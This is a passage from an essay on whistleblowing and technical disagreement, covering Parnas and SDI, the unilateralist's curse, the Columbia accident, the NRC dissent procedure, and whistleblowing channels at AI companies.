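Parnas argued that nobody could do this with a missile defence. The programmers would not know the characteristics of the enemy's missiles and decoys before the battle, and the enemy could change them that day. An attack might destroy parts of the computer network, and nobody could predict which. Designers know how to make software cope with failed components when the failures are predictable, rare and independent, but these would not be. The programmers could not test the software realistically beforehand, and they would have no time to repair it during a war that might last less than an hour.

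Parnas concluded about the SDI software that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he explained why this was enough to defeat Reagan's goal, without his having to show that the software would fail. A country that cannot trust its defence has to keep its nuclear deterrent, even if the defence would have worked.

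The New York Times reported the resignation two weeks later in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). According to the article, Parnas had written that it was "our duty, as scientists and engineers" to tell the president that they had no technological magic. He had also told Commander James Offutt, the official who received the letter, that Offutt would certainly find software experts who disagreed. Parnas thought many researchers saw the programme as a pot of gold.

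Offutt conceded that existing programming methods would probably not be reliable enough, but said that the panel's job was to explore new ones. He believed that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Other critics of Parnas told the Los Angeles Times that he had judged the idea too soon. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist on the panel, said he was not convinced either way about whether the system was feasible.

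The panel gave its own answer in December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years. It also called battle management, including communications and control, "the paramount strategic defense problem", and accepted that software technology faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability. It proposed designing the whole defence so that the parts needed less tight coordination, which would let engineers test small portions and infer how the full system would perform.

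This was a serious reply to the argument about testing. But the panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It thought they could be useful by making a Soviet planner less sure that an attack would succeed. Parnas had asked whether anyone could trust the system enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Software good enough for the panel's purpose might still fall far short of that standard, so the two conclusions conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines.

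The dispute reached a Senate subcommittee the same month. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared the system to the US telephone network, which worked reliably despite small failures. Parnas answered that people used the telephone network constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. He also said that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs. Danny Cohen, who had led the panel's work, said that software could do the job. Outsiders can partly judge expert arguments such as the one about the telephone network, because a senator need not be a programmer to see that the network gets daily use and a missile defence would not.

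Some replies concerned the critics' motives. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, accused opponents in computing of wishful thinking, saying they were too ready to find scientific support for views they held for other reasons. The draft also noted that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware. That comparison is relevant but does not answer Parnas, because engineers had been able to test and correct space software through use.

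Parnas's reasons for leaving sound much like Davis's theory. According to the introduction to *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he thought the programme was misleading the public and did not want to participate in the fraud. But complicity explains his resignation better than his decision to publish. He had attended one meeting and left little work that the programme could use. Parnas described a duty that belonged to scientists and engineers generally, because the president had asked them a question that they, unlike him, were equipped to answer.

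Publishing was also easier for Parnas than it would be for many specialists. His case relied on general facts about software and on his own experience, so he could make it without revealing secrets. He expected to lose all his military contracts, but told the interviewer that he had not. An engineer with only one employer would risk more by publishing, and might not be able to present as much evidence if it was in confidential test files.

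Jacky records in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the system. This does not prove Parnas right, because governments abandon projects for many reasons. In 1985, the senators heard one expert with strong credentials say that nobody could ever trust the software, and heard other experts with strong credentials disagree.

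## The view that a lone expert should hold back

The third view of the duty to disclose treats colleagues' rejection of a specialist's warning as a reason to hold back. When experts disagree, as they did about missile defence, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the specialist. The reason is stronger because a mistaken disclosure can do real damage.

### When equals disagree

The equal weight view holds that an epistemic peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. A peer is someone equally likely to answer the question correctly, given their ability, evidence, background knowledge, biases and the time they have spent on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains the view with the standard philosophical example, devised by the philosopher David Christensen, in which five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20% tip. One works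 out in his head that each owes $43, and another, who has always been just as good at such sums, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

Under the equal weight view, a person also cannot discount a peer's opinion by assuming it is wrong. The first friend may discount the second's answer because the second has been drinking, but not because the second got the sum wrong, since that is what they disagree about. A specialist makes the same mistake by concluding that colleagues cannot have understood the data because they would agree if they had.

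Defenders of the rival steadfast view think it can be reasonable to keep a belief when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen argues that people sometimes have evidence or insight they cannot communicate, as Boisjoly did about the blackened grease. Richard Feldman replied that the other person may have private evidence too. He imagined two people with equally good eyesight looking out the same window, where one sees the dean and the other sees nobody. Feldman thought both should become much less sure, even though neither can share the experience.

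Colleagues who lack the relevant expertise are not peers, however, and the equal weight view does not require a specialist to treat them as peers. King, in *Disagreement*, asks how often the people who disagree with us are peers at all. Even within a single dispute, someone can be a peer on one question and not on another. Boisjoly had good reason to think he knew better than Hardy's advisers how bad the damage on the cold flight was, because he had inspected the hardware. He had less reason to think he knew better whether cold had caused it. The soot from the October 1985 flight, at 75°F, was evidence against his view, and the advisers could weigh it as well as he could.

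Often a specialist cannot tell whether they or their colleagues are better placed to judge a hazard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people should then respond to disagreement much as they would if it came from a peer. That seems right about what to believe, and it means that a specialist needs a reason independent of the dispute, such as having run the tests, to give colleagues' doubts little weight.

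### The unilateralist's curse

When any member of a group can disclose information alone, the group may disclose too much, even if each member judges carefully. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an imaginary team of vaccine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

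Suppose that disclosure would be a mistake, and that ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one of them discloses is about 40%. That chance rises to 64% with twenty people and 92% with fifty.

In the general model, an action has a true value, which each of N people estimates with an independent random error, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, each person has some probability p of estimating it as positive, and the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 16%, so with four people the probability that someone acts is about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish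 and the estimates are right on average, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner's valuation has to be compared with that of everyone else who could have bid.

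Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity. People who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They described three ways to do this:

- **Talk first.** The people who could act share their data and reasoning, in the hope of reaching agreement. This takes time, and if the dispute is about releasing dangerous information, sharing it may itself do the harm.
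- **Adjust the estimate.** Each person asks what the action would be worth if everyone else who could take it thought it a bad idea. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so on any estimate above zero. With two such people the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four it should exceed 1.
- **Leave the decision to the group.** People keep their own opinions but follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. If they cannot communicate, each acts only if they think a majority would approve. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought".

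In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

A vote works less well for the specialist, because most voters may be unable to judge the hazard. Bostrom and colleagues considered limiting the vote to people who are competent enough, or extending it to everyone the decision would affect, but did not choose between them. For the Challenger launch, limiting the vote would have given the decision to people who understood the seals, while extending it would have included the crew.

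The curse also weakens as the expertise gap widens. If only one person can see a supposed hazard, only one person can wrongly disclose it, and the risk in the example is 5% rather than 40%. The 40% figure applies when many people can assess the evidence and judge it independently. Ten engineers who rely on the same faulty measurement will tend to make the same mistake, which brings the risk closer to 5%. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this point about a guru's followers, whose majority view adds little to the guru's own opinion. Likewise, if nine managers disagree with a specialist but all relied on one engineer's analysis, their disagreement counts as one opinion.

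### What a mistaken disclosure can cost

Disclosure can also harm the organisation and the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes the common belief that employees owe their employer loyalty, which includes not telling outsiders things that would harm it. Because an external report can bring investigations and restrictions that also hurt innocent colleagues, the entry sets conditions much like De George's, including that disclosure be a last resort. Loyalty still allows an employee to object inside the organisation, as a loyal opposition does, by pressing for correction without trying to bring the institution down.

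The philosopher Ronald Duska denied that employees owe companies any loyalty. He argued that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, which employment does not. As Purdy (2019) summarises his view in *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, the company wants profit and reputation while the employee wants money and a career. Oxford University Press notes that, for whistleblowers, this leaves only a conflict between what they owe society and what they owe themselves, since they can expect reprisals.

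Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, replied that Duska is wrong whether the phrase about self-sacrifice is read narrowly or broadly. If it is read narrowly, loyalty also belongs in relationships that don't fit it, and if it is read broadly, employment does fit it. Corvino still agreed that loyalty does not conflict with a duty to blow the whistle. Larmer, another philosopher, also thought the two entirely compatible, and by Purdy's account his reason was that whistleblowing deters wrongdoing and so protects the business in the end. That reason is weaker when the warning is a false alarm, because there was no wrongdoing to deter. Even if Duska is right about companies, an engineer's colleagues are people, and they may lose their jobs if the engineer gets a product withdrawn over a fault that does not exist.

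Confidentiality is a separate obligation from loyalty, because an employee who feels no loyalty can still promise to keep a secret. The NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* forbids engineers to reveal information without the client's or employer's consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. This exception allows for the code's duty to notify an appropriate authority of a danger. The society's ethics board has applied these rules based on how much the engineer knew. In one case, an engineer left some information out of a report at the client's request and told no public agency. The board found this reasonable because he had only "general surmise and speculation" about a cause. In another, it held that an engineer acted unethically by not telling tenants and public authorities what he had found.

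Companies may regard even limited disclosures as breaches. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute. According to Purdy, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. This offers little protection to a specialist who has found a design that is dangerous but legal.

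Some information is dangerous in itself. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, a magazine whose staff pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s. Until then, perhaps four governments had known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff thought open debate about nuclear policy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. A safety warning can carry a similar risk if the evidence for a weakness also shows people how to exploit it.

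A disclosure can be impossible to undo even when only a few people hear it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormously powerful explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the weapon, but he could not take back the idea because his colleagues were able to act on it without him.

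### How likely the hazard has to be

Suppose 2% of designs are hazardous, and an expert catches 80% of the hazards but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe designs. Out of 1,000 designs, 20 are hazardous, and the expert warns about 16 of them. The other 980 are safe, and the expert warns about 49 of those. Only 16 of the 65 warnings, about a quarter, are correct. An expert who is right about 95% of safe designs can still be wrong in most warnings, because safe designs are so much more common than hazardous ones.

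A warning that is probably false may still justify action. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and H the harm averted by acting on a real hazard, minus the cost of acting. If the probability of a hazard is p, acting gains pH on average and loses (1 − p)C, so the gain is larger when p is above C/(C + H). If C is $10 million and H is $1 billion, that threshold is about 1%, and a warning with a one in four chance of being right far exceeds it. Acting on all 65 warnings would waste $490 million on the false ones and avert $16 billion of harm.

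The case for restraint therefore depends on how much a mistake would cost, which varies greatly with how the expert discloses the hazard. H is $1 billion in all the examples below.

| Response to the warning | Cost if the hazard is not real | Worthwhile if the chance of a hazard is above |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential report that prompts a test | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Halting the design | $10 million | 1% |
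| Public release that also exposes a dangerous secret | $1 billion | 50% |

On these figures, an expert with a 25% chance of being right should not release the information publicly but has an overwhelming case for reporting it confidentially. The argument for restraint therefore applies mainly to irreversible disclosures. It gives very little reason to keep quiet when a report would lead only to a test and the recipient cannot misuse the information.

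The same figures can be used to work out how much a colleague's disagreement should matter. If a second, equally reliable expert examines the design independently and finds nothing wrong, the chance of a hazard falls from 25% to about 6%. It falls to 1.4% if two such experts find nothing wrong, and to 0.3% if three do. Halting the design remains worthwhile until the third expert finds nothing wrong, and a confidential test is worthwhile even then. A colleague who cannot follow the analysis would find nothing wrong whether or not the hazard was real, so their disagreement leaves the chance at 25%.

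If the second expert agrees with the warning instead, the chance rises to 84%, which is high enough to justify even the public release in the table. A specialist who wants to go public therefore has a strong reason to have another competent person check the warning first, though there may be nobody else who knows enough to do so.

Experts rarely know their own false alarm rate, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on it. If the expert raised false alarms on 20% of safe designs, about 8% of the warnings would be right, which is still above the threshold for halting. The estimate of H is a bigger problem, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify acting on almost no evidence. C is also easy to underestimate. Even when the test is cheap, C should include the risk that false alarms teach listeners to discount warnings.

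### When silence is the mistake

A specialist who is unsure whether a hazard exists can suspend judgement about it, but must still either warn others or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a doctor torn between surgery and medication, whose patient goes without surgery while she deliberates. Likewise, a specialist who waits for colleagues to agree is choosing silence for now, and if a launch is scheduled for the next morning, there may be no later chance to warn anyone.

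Bostrom and colleagues recognised that the curse can work in reverse. When an action needs everyone's cooperation, one person who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it, and this becomes more likely as more people hold a veto. If a company investigates a hazard only when all ten department heads agree, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a justified investigation will be blocked about 40% of the time.

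In their model, wrongly staying silent is less of a concern when anyone can speak, because with enough people somebody will probably speak anyway. This does not hold when only one person understands the danger, and it is less likely to hold when everybody has the same reason to keep quiet. Suppose ten experts can each recognise a real hazard 80% of the time, but fear of losing their jobs means that only one in ten of those who see it will report it. Each then has an 8% chance of reporting, and there is a 43% chance that nobody does. The same fear would cut the chance of a false disclosure in the earlier example from 40% to about 5%. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and for a confidential report about a fatal hazard it clearly is not.

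The main historical objection to the principle of conformity is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified record of how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues answered that a vote among a wider group might have gone the other way, and that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who were right than those who were wrong. They also conceded that following their principle would make matters worse if other pressures already make people too reluctant to act alone.

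*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters usually discourage people from acting alone already. This argument is more convincing for employees who fear dismissal than for people who can publish dangerous information at little risk to themselves. A commenter on it suggests that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own judgements but relying on several people's judgements for important actions. For a specialist, this means continuing to believe the warning if the evidence supports it, while taking it to someone who can arrange an independent check. This doesn't help if everyone who could order the check is free to ignore the request.

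## The view that the organisation must make itself able to hear

The fourth view places the main duty on those who run the organisation, since they are the people free to ignore a warning. They must make sure that a warning reaches someone who can judge it and has the power to act. On this view, the organisation has already failed if a danger comes to light only because an engineer gives up a career to expose it.

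Davis, whose complicity theory gives the specialist a duty to disclose, also asked how employers and employees could avoid the need for whistleblowing. In *Avoiding the Tragedy of Whistleblowing* (1989), he treated it as a sign that an organisation's ordinary ways of passing on bad news had broken down. The two positions are compatible, because a specialist can have a duty that they would seldom have to act on in a better-run organisation.

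Researchers who study safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats danger, also look beyond the individual. David Mayer, a management researcher, found that supervisors and co-workers play a critical role in whether an employee reports wrongdoing, according to the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*. He contrasted this with the conventional belief that character decides it. Mayer studied unethical behaviour, which colleagues can usually recognise. When the problem is a technical hazard, they may discourage the specialist in good faith, because they think the specialist is wrong.

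A hotline does not change any of this. In *The Whistleblowing Paradox*, Ames and Jamal (2026) describe a financial firm with an anonymous reporting system, legal protections and executive support. Eighteen months after the launch, hardly anyone used the system, and an audit had found misconduct that staff should have reported much earlier.

### Columbia and the burden of proof

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger, and this time the engineers had asked only for photographs. As Columbia climbed to orbit on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. It was larger than any they had seen, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, but no camera had a conclusive view of it. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, co-chaired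 by Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

The team estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which engineers had calibrated on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's heat-resistant tiles, but the team discounted the result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles. They needed to see the wing to make a better estimate, and the US military had equipment that might photograph it in orbit.

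On 19 January Rocha e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. Two days later the team asked him to request photographs. He wrote to Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate, that without them the analysis might give answers ranging from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Rocha went through his own department because the managers in charge of the flight had taken little part in the team's work. Those managers later regarded the request as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed.

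Two other requests had reached NASA officials by different routes, and on the morning of 22 January one official, Wayne Hale, asked the military to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None of them knew of one, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes. Ham never asked the team analysing the strike. A contractor's manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". Most team members shrugged when investigators later asked them what that meant.

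Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images by another route. He declined, thinking that the same managers would still have to agree. She and a colleague still raised his concern with a flight director, who made enquiries and concluded that it was "a dead issue".

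On 24 January the Mission Management Team spent about three minutes on the damage analysis and was told that there was no safety-of-flight issue. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven crew members.

Rocha had accepted the analysis himself. On 26 January he reported its last part, about possible damage near the landing-gear door, and wrote that it showed no danger to the shuttle's return. The next day a manager asked the engineers whether they agreed with the completed work, and they all did, though most structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures. The engineers had said that they could not tell without photographs whether the wing had a hole in it, and had then made their best estimate, so the managers were not overruling people who had told them there was one.

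The Board found that managers had made engineers "produce evidence that the system was unsafe rather than prove that it was safe". After Challenger, Lund had described the same reversal of the burden of proof. On Columbia the demand was also circular, because the team needed images to show a danger and had to show a danger to get the images.

The usual rule needs some adapting for a shuttle in orbit. Before a launch, doubt keeps the vehicle on the ground, but Columbia had to come down at some point whether it was safe or not. Under the adapted rule, anyone who refused to find out more should have had to explain why. Photographs would have meant turning the shuttle and interrupting some experiments, while an undetected hole could kill seven people, so even a small chance of a hole justified looking.

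According to notes that the Board obtained, Ham's reason was that they could do nothing about any damage they saw. That would have been a good reason if true, but nobody had checked. At the Board's request, NASA later worked out what it could have done if managers had sought images by the third day of the flight. The crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February, and ground staff working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to fetch them by 10 February. The plan needed almost everything to go right, and it would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam. Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, thought that we would probably never know whether NASA could have prevented the loss.

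Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA's rules would have delayed if foam turned out to be a serious problem. The Board wanted to separate such decisions from the schedule, so it recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

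The Board also recommended an agreement to make photographing every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement. This much smaller reform may be even more helpful to a specialist who cannot persuade colleagues, because nobody has to win an argument to get a test that happens on every flight.

According to Rocha, NASA set up the technical authority before it flew again and gave the head of engineering at Johnson a seat on the Mission Management Team, which now met daily. Engineers who disagreed had several new ways to object, including an appeal to the head of NASA. But in 2011 Rocha warned that managers are most willing to listen right after an accident and grow less willing over time. NASA's managers were already inviting dissent less strongly than before.

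### A formal procedure for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a procedure for specialists on its staff who think the agency has made a mistake. Suppose an NRC engineer believes the agency was wrong to accept a certain type of valve. Under the NRC's (2023) directive, she should first discuss this informally with her supervisor. If the agency's position is still a draft, she can use the non-concurrence process. Once the position is established, she can file a differing professional opinion. Contractors can file one too.

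The NRC's Office of Enforcement assigns the case to a senior manager, such as the director of an office or region. The manager works with the engineer to set up a panel of employees who know the subject, and can bring in help from outside the agency if the question is highly specialised. The panel examines the claim and makes recommendations. The manager then makes a decision and must explain it to the engineer. The agency aims to finish within 135 business days.

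If the engineer is dissatisfied, she can appeal to the NRC's most senior staff official, the Executive Director for Operations. If the office involved reports directly to the commissioners who head the agency, the appeal goes to them instead. The manager who made the first decision submits a statement on the disputed points, and the agency aims to settle the appeal within 77 business days. At any point, the engineer can take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowing by federal employees.

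This procedure addresses the expertise gap. People who know the subject examine the claim, and a manager who rejects it has to explain why. It does less to guarantee independence, because the panel's members are colleagues and a manager still makes the decision.

It is also slow, because the two targets add up to 212 business days, or about ten months. Under the directive, senior officials must act on anything of immediate safety significance, and the 2023 revision added a faster track. But someone has to recognise that a case is urgent, and the engineer and her managers may disagree about that.

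The NRC has reviewed the procedure several times. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the differing professional opinions and non-concurrence programmes, including concerns about trust, independence and the qualifications of the people who reviewed and decided cases. The agency's records confirmed the complaints about delay but held no data on the rest. His interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep both programmes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. That would be a good reason to keep a grievance procedure, but a safety procedure that never changed a decision would be catching no mistakes, if there were any to catch.

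Many staff do not trust the procedure. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to use it to raise a safety concern. The union is an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General also found that employees feared negative consequences from using either programme. In 2015, 68% of staff agreed that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to the union's *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

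People who had filed formal objections were gloomier. About three quarters of those who answered a 2013 survey reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The inspector general's office substantiated several of the complaints about reviews.

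The figures on filers are uncertain because there are so few filers. Utility Dive reported that every response to a 2016 survey described exclusion from work and lost promotion, but the Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledged that all the responses might have come from one person. When the NRC (2018) released its study of reprisals, it blacked out the filers' answers so that readers could not identify the filers. Former NRC commissioners, leaders and staff were still discussing how to improve the procedure in June 2025, at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

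### Reporting channels at AI companies

The *Right to Warn* letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The first committed a company not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or to punish such criticism by withholding earned pay or equity. (OpenAI had just backed away from exit agreements that threatened to do this.) The second committed it to "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". That wording appears in *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry.

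The third principle was "a culture of open criticism", in which staff could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The last, which Axios quotes, was not to retaliate against people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. Neither met the second principle, under which staff could reach an independent body with the expertise to understand them.

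The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed companies about how their reporting policies worked. Four gave details, and all four said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring them to be certain. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said they also cover credible safety concerns when nobody has broken a policy, which is important for a specialist who has found a hazard but no wrongdoing. The fourth listed only violations of law.

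Their answers about expertise were less consistent. All four claimed that their investigators could engage outside experts without approval. But when the institute asked how investigators got the technical knowledge they needed, one company listed only the authority to consult its own AI experts. Another also had AI experts within the reporting function and a budget for outside experts.

These were the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders could check little in them. When AIWI rated six companies, all had disclosed that they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, and none had published data on what happened to reports. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public, citing Google's code of conduct, but AIWI did not credit it with a public policy. Anthropic had told the institute that it expected to share more soon. California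 now requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, though having a channel does not show that it works.

The companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, have similar gaps. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve would have scored 75%, so most could improve a great deal by copying one another. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise.

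AIWI's interviews suggest that some AI employees distrust internal reporting much as NRC staff do. Many of the insiders it interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system. One survey respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal reporting. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to it, so it is hard to know how widespread these fears are.

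AIWI also runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders who are unsure whether a worry is justified. An insider sends an independent expert a question worded to reveal nothing confidential. This gives a specialist whose colleagues cannot understand the hazard a way to get a competent second opinion, and it can stop a false alarm before it harms anyone.

The service works best for general questions. Without mentioning the shuttle, Boisjoly could have asked a rubber expert whether an O-ring would spring back slowly at 28°F. Rocha's question would have been much harder to disguise, because the answer depended on the size, speed and angle of one piece of foam and on where it struck. An AI researcher whose evidence is the behaviour of an unreleased model may have the same difficulty. The expert also has no power over the company, and can only make the insider more or less confident.

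### When the people who run the channel cannot judge the claim

A reporting channel can do harm if the people who run it do not understand what they receive. A lawyer or personnel officer with a technical report will naturally ask the specialist's managers whether it has merit, and these may be the same people who could not follow the original warning. Meanwhile, the company can tell everyone that the matter is under review. An engineer who follows De George and exhausts the internal channels before going public will also have to wait longer to do so if the channel is slower.

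Asking an expert does not always solve this. Managers of the Columbia flight relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as an authority on the shuttle's heat protection, who told them to expect nothing worse than some gouged tiles. But the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a material in which he was not an expert. The Board noted that nobody had properly questioned the limits of his expertise.

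People who cannot judge a hazard can still run a useful reporting channel if their job is to get claims examined, not to decide whether they are true. They can ask the analysts what they need, find a reviewer whom both sides accept, and delay a risky step until there is an answer. For example, someone who knew nothing about foam could have asked the Debris Assessment Team whether it wanted photographs.

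Deadlines also help, because they make it harder to bury a report by delaying it. One company told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days and reaches an outcome within 90, and that the person reporting may go to regulators if it misses a deadline. A crew with a month's supplies, though, could not have waited 90 days.

Anonymity, which the *Right to Warn* letter asked for, suits this kind of warning rather badly. If only one person in a company understands a hazard, a report about it identifies that person, however secure the reporting software is. Staying anonymous also makes it harder for the specialist to answer colleagues' questions. The specialist probably needs protection from retaliation more than anonymity.

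The view that the duty falls mainly on the organisation gives little guidance to a specialist whose organisation has failed to meet it. In a copy of his slides kept by NASA, Rocha asked what engineers should do when managers refuse "a gravely urgent request", and whether they should stand down. After the accident, managers said that engineers with a safety concern were obliged to tell them. The Board replied that leaders had "a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation" to create ways for engineers to be heard.

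The managers' obligation was surely greater, since Ham could have let the military's planning go ahead and Rocha could not order it. But Rocha had an e-mail ready to send and a colleague offering to help, and using either would have risked far less than calling the press.

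## Whether non-experts can tell a real warning from a false one

When managers refuse a request that an engineer calls gravely urgent, they may be ignoring a real danger or sensibly declining to chase a false alarm, and if they lack the engineer's knowledge, they may not know which. All four views of the duty to disclose depend on how well such people can tell the difference. De George's impartial observer has to recognise good evidence. On Davis's view, an engineer has a duty to speak whether or not anyone can judge what she says, but a mistaken disclosure does much less damage if listeners can spot the mistake. Whether they can also matters to a lone expert deciding whether to hold back. An organisation cannot run a useful reporting channel unless somebody in it can separate real warnings from false ones.

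### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice does not trust her own opinions on the subject and has no time to become an expert. Goldman thought she could still look at the two experts' arguments, credentials, standing, interests, and track records, and at how many other experts are on each side.

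Alvin Goldman called a statement esoteric if a novice cannot check it and exoteric if she can. Most of the premises in a technical argument are esoteric, and the novice usually cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion either. But she can watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no reply, that is some sign that the first knows more.

A lone warner may well lose this kind of debate. On the Challenger call, Boisjoly had no further data to offer when the others raised the soot from a warmer flight. A listener who applied Goldman's test would probably have sided with NASA. The test favours people who can put their evidence into words, and Goldman warned that a quick, polished debater can seem better informed than he is.

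Counting experts goes against a lone warner from the start, but Goldman showed that the count can be worthless. Suppose that expert X would call a part safe 80% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it is not. Hearing X call it safe should multiply the novice's odds that it is safe by 80/20, or 4. If a second expert, Y, agrees, she should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

P(Y agrees | X says safe, and it is safe) / P(Y agrees | X says safe, and it is not)

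If Y is as reliable as X and tested the part independently, the ratio is again 4, and the two opinions together multiply the odds by 16. But if Y agrees with X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman thought that experts in the same field influence one another so much that a novice should not assume they are independent. A manager can partly check their independence by asking each person who rejects a warning whether they examined the evidence or relied on somebody who had.

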